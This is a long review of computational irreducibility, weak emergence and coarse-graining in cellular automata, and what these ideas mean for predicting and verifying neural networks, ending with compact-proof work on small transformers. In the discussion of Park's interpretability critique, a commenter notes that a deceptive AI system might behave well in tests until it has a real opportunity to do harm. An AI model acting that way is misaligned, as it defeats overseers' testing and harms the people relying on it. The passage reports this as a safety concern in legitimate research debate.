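Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the laws of nature and the state of every particle. Bedau argues that even this intellect would have to simulate the R-pentomino, though it could do so far faster than we can. Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist, regardless of what anyone knows or how quickly anyone thinks. If every derivation of the R-pentomino's fate is a simulation, the intellect has to simulate it too.

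*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection to this view by the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who holds that a notion based on what people can't derive describes only the limits of their knowledge. Bedau answers that whether a shorter derivation exists is a mathematical fact. That seems right, but he concedes that he knows of no proof that the R-pentomino's fate has no shorter derivation. His evidence is that nobody has found one. The claim about Laplace's calculator is therefore conditional: if no shortcut exists, the calculator doesn't have one either.

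### Wolfram's automata

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, observed that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step. Some systems allow a much faster method. For example, an astronomer can use a formula to calculate where an idealised planet will be on a given date, without following it through every orbit in between. Wolfram conjectured that most systems allow no such shortcut.

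Wolfram came to this view through experiments with cellular automata, which are grids of cells, like the Game of Life, that update by a fixed local rule. The simplest kind has a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, which he numbered 0 to 255.

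Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Writing black as 1, white as 0 and $\oplus$ for "exactly one of the two", two steps of the rule give

$$(a_{i-2} \oplus a_i) \oplus (a_i \oplus a_{i+2}) = a_{i-2} \oplus a_{i+2},$$

because $a_i$ appears twice and cancels. Two steps therefore amount to applying the same rule to cells at distance 2. By the same argument, four steps use distance 4, and $2^k$ steps use distance $2^k$. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven passes over any starting row produce the row a million steps later.

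Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30. Under this rule, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black, but not both. The "at least one" condition doesn't cancel. Rule 30 produces a random-looking pattern from a single black cell, but this is only weak evidence of irreducibility, since rule 90 also looks random when the starting row is random.

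In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram writes that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. He also claims that almost no behaviour that seems complex to us can have an easy theory. He bases this on a conjecture that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is a universal computer, meaning that with a suitable starting state it can carry out any computation. If the systems we want to predict are as powerful as the computers we predict them with, we shouldn't expect to predict them in far fewer steps than they take themselves.

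Part of this argument is a theorem. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems need, for example, roughly $n^2$ steps for an input of length $n$, and that no program does substantially better. A universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run the best program for such a problem with little loss of speed. A method that always predicted the machine's result much faster than the machine runs would therefore solve the problem in fewer steps than the proven minimum, which is impossible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) conclude in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than about the square of a logarithm.

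The Game of Life and rule 110 are both universal, but the theorem applies to them less directly because they may simulate other machines inefficiently, which would allow larger speed-ups. The theorem also rules out only shortcuts that work for every starting state. It does not rule out a shortcut for a particular one, such as a single black cell in rule 110 or the R-pentomino in the Game of Life.

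### What "no faster method" has to mean

If the first row has one black cell, the pattern can spread one cell on each side per step, so row $n$ has up to $2n + 1$ cells, and computing all the rows up to it takes about $n^2$ updates. Just writing down row $n$ takes about $2n$ operations. Zwirn and Delahaye show that for rule 90 and several others, a direct method needs work proportional to $n$. For rules 30 and 110, they know of no method that does better than $n^2$.

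In defining irreducibility, Zwirn and Delahaye ignore constant factors and compare only how fast computing time grows with $n$. If they required that no program be faster than the automaton, no automaton would qualify, because there is always a faster program. For example, a program can use a table that lists, for every possible row of 15 cells, what the middle five will be after five steps. The table has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ entries and lets the program advance five steps at a time. A larger table gives a greater speedup, but any particular table speeds up the calculation by at most a fixed factor.

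Storing answers is another trivial way to save time. The fastest program for any single question just prints the answer, which for the R-pentomino is "1,103". The definition therefore requires one program that gives the right row for every $n$, which rules out a table of the first million rows because it lacks the next one. Bedau's definition concerns single cases, so it can't exclude stored answers in this way, though he could reply that printing a number doesn't derive it.

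Zwirn and Delahaye also want the definition to express Wolfram's idea that every method has to follow the same path. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because a program could compute every row with its last cell flipped and correct that cell only in row $n$. It would never write down the true intermediate rows, but it would not count as a shortcut. They therefore define an automaton as irreducible if every program that computes row $n$ for all $n$ passes through approximations of the earlier rows, in order. An approximation here is data from which one fixed program can recover the true row with an amount of computation that is negligible compared with the average step.

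They use this to prove that irreducibility rules out faster methods. Let $T(n)$ be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation needs to reach row $n$. Any program that computes row $n$ for an irreducible automaton can be changed to also recover each true row along the way. The recoveries together add negligible time compared with $T(n)$. The changed program is a step-by-step simulation, so it takes at least on the order of $T(n)$ time, and the original program must take about as long.

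Some other versions include the conclusion in the definition. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines a system as irreducible if, for almost all starting states, predicting $t$ steps takes time at least proportional to $t$. Its theorem that no shortcut exists follows immediately. Taken literally, the definition might even include rule 90, because just writing down a row of $2t + 1$ cells takes time proportional to $t$.

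Zwirn and Delahaye proved what would follow if an automaton were irreducible, but they had no proven example. Their candidates included rules 30 and 110, the powers of two in decimal notation, and the $n$th prime number. The last two fail because both can be computed by shortcuts. Repeated squaring gets from 2 to $2^{1024}$ in ten multiplications, and for large $n$ computing $2^n$ this way takes far less work than writing out every smaller power. Mathematicians can also find the $n$th prime without listing all the primes before it. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) proposes other candidates but says that none could yet be rigorously proven irreducible. At that time, even the existence of a computationally irreducible function in this sense was an open problem.

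### Predicting the large scale

People rarely need to know the colour of every cell. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for simpler automata that predict only large-scale features. They divided a row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block by a single symbol, which discards information. A new automaton $B$ is a valid coarse-graining of the original automaton $A$ if

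$$C\big(A^{Nt}(x)\big) = B^{t}\big(C(x)\big) \qquad \text{for every starting row } x \text{ and every } t,$$

where $C$ replaces the blocks by symbols, $A^{Nt}$ means $Nt$ steps of the original and $B^t$ means $t$ steps of the new automaton. In other words, simplifying first and then running $B$ gives exactly the same result as running $A$ and then simplifying.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. They suspected that their computers were too slow to find coarse-grainings for these rules, but they couldn't rule out that none exist.

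Rule 146 shows what a coarse-graining can capture. It turns a cell black if all three cells are black, or if exactly one of the three is black and it is a neighbour. The resulting pattern looks random, but checking the possible predecessors shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five. A run of three or more black cells therefore forms only from a longer run. Each run loses a cell at both ends in every step, so a run of length $L$ has length $L - 2t$ after $t$ steps, as long as at least three cells are left. In the coarse-graining, a block of three cells counts as black only if all three are black. The new automaton is rule 128, which makes black regions shrink.

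This prediction is exact and can be made without simulating the random-looking details, but it is not very informative. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black run is usually about 20 cells, so within about ten steps no long runs are left, and the coarse description is white everywhere from then on.

The result for rule 110 is weaker still. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can't arise under this rule, so it can occur only in the starting row. A coarse-graining that registers only this sequence correctly predicts that it will be absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial. Their more interesting example is a universal automaton with 14 colours, built by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. A coarse-grained version with four colours tracks some persistent structures and only copies each cell from one step to the next. This worked after Israeli and Goldenfeld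 filled the unused entries in the automaton's rule table with a copying instruction, so it doesn't show that universal automata in general have informative coarse-grainings.

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), an earlier letter by the same two researchers, makes the logical point with a simple construction. Each cell has a letter, which evolves by rule 110, and a digit, which evolves by rule 128. Predicting the whole system is at least as hard as predicting rule 110, but predicting the digits is easy. The paper describes rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal. Rule 110 is only a candidate by Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition, but the construction would work with any irreducible automaton in its place.

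### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, uses results like these to object to Bedau and to Philippe Huneman, a philosopher with a similar account. Both rely on irreducibility to explain why no observer can predict emergent behaviour. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that on every available interpretation, irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction.

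If irreducibility rests on undecidability, it rules out a single algorithm that predicts correctly from every starting state, but not several algorithms that each cover many of them. If it concerns how fast computing time grows, it guarantees nothing about predictions over short times. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of bacteria that double in every generation. Counting them one by one takes exponentially many additions, but for up to about ten generations this is faster than a badly written program whose running time grows only linearly. If irreducibility means that prediction is NP-hard, an approximate answer may still be easy to compute.

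Scientific predictions are never perfect. Meteorologists grade forecasts with the Brier score, which ranges from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 2 for one who is always certain and wrong. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means "not perfectly predictable", every natural phenomenon is emergent and the concept is useless. If it means "not predictable well enough", irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability.

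The objection is right that the inference fails, but that doesn't mean approximate prediction is usually easy. Some NP-hard problems, such as finding the maximum output of a ReLU network, remain NP-hard even when a rough answer is enough. Approximate prediction can therefore be hard too, but this has to be proved separately.

Bedau also has a good reply that requiring perfect accuracy doesn't make everything emergent in his own examples. The Game of Life has no measurement error, and perfect prediction is often possible. A short argument gives the glider's exact position after four million steps, and rule 90 has an exact shortcut. Whether the R-pentomino grows forever is also a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear what an approximately correct answer would be.

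This doesn't help with physical systems, where Bedau and Huneman also want to apply the concept. There the best reply is to fix a property and a margin of error, and ask how the computation needed to predict that property grows with time. Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts a pendulum with a ball in a pinball machine. Nobody can predict either perfectly. But the formula for an ideal pendulum gives its position to the nearest millimetre with about as much work for the thousandth swing as for the tenth, whereas predicting the ball's position to the nearest centimetre seems to require following every bounce. This difference is observable and doesn't depend on perfect accuracy. It also fits Bedau's definition, which concerns a particular macrostate rather than the state of every part. Huneman can add that the most interesting emergent systems are those where no shortcut predicts the details but one does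 predict some large-scale regularity.

To defend this reply, Bedau and Huneman would have to show for each property and margin of error that nothing beats simulation, and they couldn't infer this from the irreducibility of the exact process. They would also have to say how to measure the amount of computation. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure degrees of emergence by the amount of simulation needed, and found that the result depends partly on the formal language used to describe the system. Growth rates are less sensitive to such choices but can still depend on them. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that checking whether a text reads the same backwards takes about $n^2$ steps on a one-tape Turing machine and about $n$ steps on a two-tape machine.

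*Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) offers some support for both sides. It proves that some systems' behaviour eventually becomes emergent for every observer, whatever formal theory the observer uses. But the result holds only in the long run, and over any finite period some observer may be able to predict what happens.

### Exact trajectories and aggregate properties

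A system's trajectory is the complete sequence of states it passes through. Even if there is no shortcut for computing the exact trajectory, there may be one for computing an average, a total or some other large-scale property. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room. The molecules move chaotically, but the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature without the need to track individual molecules.

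Questions about a system's large-scale behavior can be hard to answer. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pattern in the Game of Life, whether it ever settles down, even though the answer is just yes or no. *Mastering Uncertainty* therefore goes too far in concluding that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables.

A property can also be predictable across many cases while each individual case remains uncertain. Suppose observers run thousands of random Life patterns and find that 90 percent quickly produce a glider. They can expect about 900 of the next thousand patterns to do the same without running any of them. If they assign each pattern a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score will be about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for someone who always gives even odds. To score 0, they would have to know which patterns won't quickly produce a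 glider, and for most patterns the only known way to find out is to run them.

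## Do these claims apply to trained neural networks?

Trained networks resemble cellular automata in that anyone with a network's weights has everything that determines its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know every operation in a network to arbitrary precision and still can't easily predict what the network will do. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the limits of prediction more to the difficulty of understanding networks than to a mismatch between theory and reality. Some writers go further and argue that networks are irreducible or weakly emergent, and that studying the weights therefore can't replace running the network.

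### The argument from ecology

One version of this argument is about ecosystems. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage et al., 2011) argues that they are probably computationally irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, ecological communities are very complex, and living things keep making new kinds of states possible.

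Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, uses this reasoning to criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal values. Park thinks large networks resemble biological systems because training, like evolution, produces structure that nobody designed. If the three reasons also hold for an AI agent in its environment, the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in that exact environment. Only coarse models would then give predictions that hold up in new situations, and those predictions would be narrow. Park's example is Fisher's principle, which correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but covers only that one trait. Park therefore favours simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions available to an AI.

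Every step here is a plausibility argument, and nobody has proved that ecosystems are irreducible. Two of the three reasons also depend on an open-ended environment, so they apply much better to agents than to a network that labels images.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action without running it, but replied that safety doesn't require this. Nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who learned that it searches through possible moves and rates winning positions highly could guess that it will play well. Park answered that finding such facts about an advanced AI would take a lot of luck, and that experiments in a secure environment are a more efficient source of information. The commenter responded that experiments can also miss dangers, since a deceptive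 system might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm.

Park also cites the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion without producing an accurate causal model of the brain. Another commenter, who had worked in neuroscience, thought this was a poor guide to neural networks. Interpretability researchers know the complete wiring, the learning rule and the training data, and they can read every internal value and repeat an experiment on identical copies. Park's post had already argued that better access would speed up the work only moderately, because it doesn't remove irreducibility. That is true for predicting an agent's exact path, but the commenters were asking for much less.

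A more general objection is that predictability comes in degrees, while calling a system "irreducible" treats predictability as all or nothing. Ecology and chemistry both use coarse models, but ecological predictions often fail under new conditions, while chemical ones tend to hold. Neural networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to reproduce, as in chemistry, so it's hard to know in advance which field interpretability will resemble. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that, for cellular automata, the chance of finding some valid coarse description approaches certainty as the scale grows, but it's an open question whether such a description is informative.

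### Invariants

Another reply is that simulation is only one way to learn about a system's future. A weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, where $x$ is its distance from the resting point. Its energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0.$$

The energy is an invariant, meaning it never changes, so the weight can never be further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the resting point. This bound holds for all future time and requires no simulation.

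A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, is a better example than the spring, because a formula gives the spring's exact path. The double pendulum's motion can be chaotic, and no comparable formula is known for it. But without friction its energy stays constant, which limits how fast the arms can swing.

Learned systems can have provable invariants, although the examples in the verification competition's benchmarks have at most six inputs. The Lyapunov functions and safety certificates in those benchmarks serve the same purpose for a controller as energy does for the spring. Developers can look for an invariant in a trained network or train a network to have one. But training does not automatically provide invariants the way physics provides conservation laws, so a complex system built from neural networks may have no similar simplification. This is a reasonable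 worry for large language models.

### Abilities that appear during training

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies Bedau's definition to training instead. Havlík hypothesises that the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it, and prefers to call this "realisation" rather than "simulation".

Part of the evidence is that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Havlík also cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect training as much as choosing all new starting weights.

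Training fits Bedau's definition quite well because it is a long process in which each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. But this evidence doesn't rule out shortcuts. Havlík discusses an objection by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argue that sudden jumps can come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^4$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of a correct whole answer rises from 6 to 66 percent, but someone tracking single digits would see no jump.

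Because the final weights are sensitive to the starting weights, nobody can expect to predict them exactly without retracing the training. This doesn't show that a network's abilities are equally unpredictable, since developers routinely train a network from different random starting weights and get similar overall accuracy. Havlík also describes scaling laws, smooth curves that relate a language model's average performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Developers can use these curves to forecast a larger model's average performance before training it, even if they can't forecast each ability.

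More importantly for verification, the hypothesis is about how the weights are found, but a verifier starts from the finished weights. Even if training were the only way to find them, a verifier might still be able to work out what they do without running the network.

The word "emergent" adds to the confusion. Krakauer and colleagues call a system emergent only if a simpler, coarse-grained description still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that meeting this definition requires evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, beyond benchmark scores. Krakauer and colleagues thus require a shortcut for predicting an emergent ability, whereas Bedau's definition rules one out. Daria Kim uses the term differently again in Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence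 Systems?* (2024), calling a network's predictive ability weakly emergent because it results entirely from interactions among the network's parts. Few people dispute that, and it leaves open how much work it takes to predict the result.

Krakauer and colleagues give a reason to expect that good coarse descriptions of trained networks will be hard to find. Gas molecules are interchangeable, so averages over them behave simply, whereas training adjusts each weight individually. They quote researchers at Anthropic, who found that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently needs an enormous causal graph.

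### Wolfram on machine learning

Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that learning itself relies on irreducibility. To make learning visible, he replaced neural networks with "rule arrays", grids of cells where each position can follow a different automaton rule. In one experiment, every position used one of two rules, and the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The learning procedure reached this goal by switching the rule at one random position at a time and keeping each change unless it made the result worse. In a variant with a target of 30 steps, the procedure took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Another array learned to approximate a numerical function after 50,000 changes.

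The finished arrays mostly look disorderly, and Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in them. He concludes that learning finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that irreducibility provides enough variety to keep the search from getting stuck. Developers can therefore guarantee in advance what a system will do only if they make it reducible, but then it can't use the full power of computation.

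The experiments show that a very simple search can find solutions that are hard to understand. They don't show that these solutions are irreducible, which Wolfram expects but doesn't prove. In the 50-step task, a person can construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position. Random changes normally miss it, so the disorder in the solutions they find comes from the search, not the task. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility" and cites the smooth training curves of large networks as a sign of regularity. It is unclear whether any of these pockets concern things people want to know.

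In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean W. Ball uses Wolfram's trade-off to warn that regulations demanding perfect explanations of neural networks are unlikely to age well. Ball still expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. This position is sensible and doesn't depend on whether networks are irreducible.

Certified training makes image classifiers easier to verify but less accurate, which is some practical evidence for a trade-off. But Wolfram's version is too general, because guaranteeing one property doesn't require the whole system to be reducible. For example, averaging a network's scores over an image and its mirror image guarantees that both images get the same scores, however complicated the network is.

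The same distinction limits the theorem, cited in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the model's outputs. The statement "The output never exceeds 2.5" is much simpler than most networks and can still be true for every input, because it doesn't specify each output.

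### One output, all inputs, or a long run

Much of this debate treats three tasks as one: predicting a single output, proving something about all inputs, and predicting a long interaction with an environment. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a theory of a large network would be a list of billions of weights, which can be used only by running the network on the input in question. Worden moves directly from this claim about single outputs to the conclusion that nobody can deduce any general property that holds across a set of inputs.

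Having to run the network to get a single output is hardly a limitation. For each token, a forward pass of GPT-2 small takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or roughly 250 million in total, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Irreducibility in the strict sense doesn't apply, because it concerns how the work grows with the number of steps, and a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers.

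Each simulation in Bedau's sense covers one starting state and one set of external conditions. Establishing a global property, one that holds for all inputs, by simulation alone would require running every input, which is infeasible even for GPT-2. A proof therefore has to handle many inputs at once.

Worden thinks this is impossible because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. That is false for a feedforward ReLU network, because its Lipschitz constant is finite. The constant may be very large, and a tiny change can still flip a label near a decision boundary, so Worden is right to worry about neighbouring inputs. But verifiers have deduced properties that hold across whole input regions, even for networks as large as VGG16.

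Worden compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Worden rightly says that testing 120 entries tells us only about those 120, but anyone who can read the table can check all of it. If the row for each number $a$ starts with $a \times 0 = 0$, and each later entry exceeds the one before it by $a$, the whole table is correct. For numbers up to 999, this takes a million easy checks. Networks are harder to verify because they have vastly more possible inputs than weights, so reading every weight once is far from checking every input.

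A global property can be hard to prove even if the system is not irreducible and every output is easy to compute. In satisfiability, for example, a computer can quickly check any one setting of the variables but may need far longer to find out whether any setting works.

Nor is it sufficient, as a network that computes rule 30 shows. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the left, middle and right cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the middle cell's next colour is

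$$a + o - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + o - 1), \qquad \text{where } o = b + c - \mathrm{ReLU}(b + c - 1).$$

Applying these two ReLUs at every position and feeding the result back in runs the automaton. Nobody knows a substantially faster way to compute the complete millionth row, but some facts about that row are easy to prove. Suppose the starting row has a finite number of black cells. The white cell just outside the leftmost black one has a white left neighbour and a black right neighbour, so it turns black. The white cell just outside the rightmost black one also turns black, and cells further out stay white. The pattern therefore grows by exactly one cell on each side at every step, and this holds for infinitely many starting rows.

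The analogy with Bedau's cases works best for looped networks like this one. A single step is trivial to compute, but when many steps each act on the result of the last, nobody knows a faster way to predict the resulting behaviour than to run them. An AI agent works in a similar loop because its actions change what it observes next, as does a language model writing a long text, because it feeds its own words back in. For systems like these, the exact course of a long run plausibly can't be found with much less work than running it. That remains a conjecture for any particular agent, and it doesn't rule out proving limits on what the agent will do.

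In this setting, simulation also achieves less than Park's argument implies. Simulating an agent in its exact environment requires knowing every input it will receive. No one knows those inputs in advance for an agent that deals with people and other software, so a test run shows only what the agent does in the test environment.

How well the analogy fits also depends on what the agent is for. A good flight controller brings a drone to the same target from many starting states, so a Lyapunov function can establish where the drone will end up without a simulation of its path. An agent that writes software or negotiates with people has no single end state, and small differences early on can lead to very different results.

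## Can understanding how a network works shorten the proof?

A proof can be very short when someone knows why a network gives the right answer, as with Bollig's three-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers. General-purpose verifiers propagate bounds through every network in much the same way, without using such knowledge. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a trained network could shorten the proof that it is accurate.

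### How the method scores an explanation

The proof must show that the network answers correctly on at least a share $b$ of all inputs, which is a lower bound on its average accuracy. One trivial method is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but usually takes far too long. Another is to assume nothing about the network, which takes no time, but the resulting bound is zero. A compact proof gives a bound well above zero with much less computation than running every input.

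A compact proof consists mainly of a verifier program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The mathematical argument that this bound holds for any weights is short and written only once, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. An explanation of how the network works is better if it leads to a shorter computation, a tighter bound, or both.

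The verifier can't assume the explanation is correct. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes this a formal condition by requiring the bound to hold for any explanation the verifier receives. A wrong explanation then leads to a weak bound but never a false one, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine produced it. Compact proofs can therefore also be used to test explanations, which is how the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) introduces them.

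### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head, no layers of ReLU units and about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the networks got 99.92 percent right on average.

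The networks all work in roughly the same way. The head gives each number an attention score, which rises by about 1.24 when the number goes up by one. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the input (40, 39, 39, 39), the 40 gets about 53 percent of the attention, and on (40, 35, 20, 8) it gets 99.8 percent. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, and so does the last number, which influences the output directly as well as through the head. Neither seems to affect accuracy, but a proof has to bound both.

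The most successful proof strategy uses only part of this explanation. Take a wrong answer $c$ and consider its lead over the right answer in the network's output. Since the head computes a weighted average, the lead is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} d_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is the attention score of the $i$th number and $d_i$ is the lead that $c$ would have if the head attended to that number alone. The denominator is always positive, so the network prefers the right answer to $c$ exactly when the numerator is negative.

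If we ignore order for a moment, the numerator for the input (50, 12, 7, 31) has the form $h(50) + h(12) + h(7) + h(31)$. Suppose the network answers correctly on (50, 12, 12, 31) and on (50, 7, 7, 31). These inputs have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, so $h$ is the same function for all three. Therefore

$$h(50) + 2h(12) + h(31) < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(50) + 2h(7) + h(31) < 0.$$

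The average of the two left-hand sides is the numerator for (50, 12, 7, 31), so that numerator is also negative. The same argument works for every wrong answer $c$, so the network must also be right on the original input, and there is no need to run it there.

The verifier therefore only needs to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It proceeds as follows:

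1. Multiply out the weight matrices once, to get tables of the attention scores and of each number's effect on each output.
2. For every choice of the three numbers, and every possible count of the third, assume the least favourable order and check that the largest number still wins.
3. Count the inputs for which all the relevant checks succeed, and divide by $64^4$.

With $v$ possible numbers and inputs of length $k$, there are about $v^3$ choices of three numbers, up to $k$ counts for each, and about $k$ operations per check. The number of operations therefore grows as $v^3k^2$. Running every input takes about $v^{k+1}kd$ operations, where $d$ is the width of the network (32 here). In practice, the cubic proof took about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 percent.

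The saving increases quickly with $k$, because $k$ is no longer in the exponent. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer inputs or a larger range of numbers. With 20 numbers per input, there are about $10^{36}$ possible inputs, and running them all would take around $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy on average, while sampling suggests that the true accuracy is about 99.5 percent. The input distribution is artificial, since every sequence is equally likely, but the proof gives a strict bound on average accuracy over far more inputs than anyone could run.

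The bounds are much too loose to rule out rare failures, though. For inputs of four numbers, the cubic proof leaves 4.7 percent of inputs unproved, nearly 60 times the networks' actual error rate.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues also tried 100 strategies that use more of the explanation and avoid checking every choice of three numbers. The network gives almost no attention to small numbers when a much larger one is present, so the verifier can treat all numbers far below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for the group. It also finds the worst direct effect of the last number without considering which other numbers are present.

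Adding separate worst cases can give a very loose bound, as in interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $f + g$, where $f = -y$, $g = y + e$, $y$ lies between 0 and 10, and $e$ is a small term between −0.1 and 0.1 that averages zero. The separate minimums are −10 and −0.1, so the bound is −10.1. If the verifier first moves the average of $g$, which is $y$, over to $f$, the large terms cancel and the bound becomes −0.1, which is exact. Someone must first notice that $g$ depends mostly on $y$. In the Max-of-4 networks, this trick raised the bound for one strategy from 35 to 70 percent with about the same amount of computation.

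The table shows averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structural assumptions are correct. Operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% (exact) | $2^{30}$ |
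| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, simplified attention | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Subcubic, cheapest attention bound | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter but the bounds worse. Gross and colleagues attribute this to the explanation not being entirely faithful. For example, they describe attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. This is very nearly true, since by a standard measure that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the attention scores. But a proof that keeps only the main pattern has to allow for everything it leaves out.

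The networks also differ in how strongly the main pattern dominates, so comparing them can test whether faithfulness matters. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound tended to be tighter when the pattern was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, dominance accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound. This is decent evidence that faithful explanations help, but only for one task and one architecture.

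### Errors that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues identify compounding structureless errors as a key obstacle. A structureless error is a small difference between the network and its explanation that follows no pattern anyone can describe. The table of attention scores, for instance, is a product of four weight matrices. Multiplying them out and then simplifying the result causes only a small error, but the multiplication takes time. To save that time, the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. In an example from Jason Gross's slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, a bound on such noise that took little compute came to about 2,732, while a method that took somewhat more compute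 gave 5.67.

Simple addition has the same problem. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 1, and a worst-case proof has to assume 1 unless it can show that some of them cancel. With multiplication, the gap between the typical and worst-case totals can be far larger.

Gross and colleagues argue that difficulties in proving things about networks are difficulties in understanding them. If an error has a hidden pattern, a better explanation might capture the pattern and tighten the bound. But they suspect that in many cases there is no short description of why errors don't compound. In those cases the explanation may already be as good as it can get, and only more computation would help. Their suspicion fits the complexity results, which suggest that some true properties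 of networks have no short proof.

### Modular addition and symmetry groups

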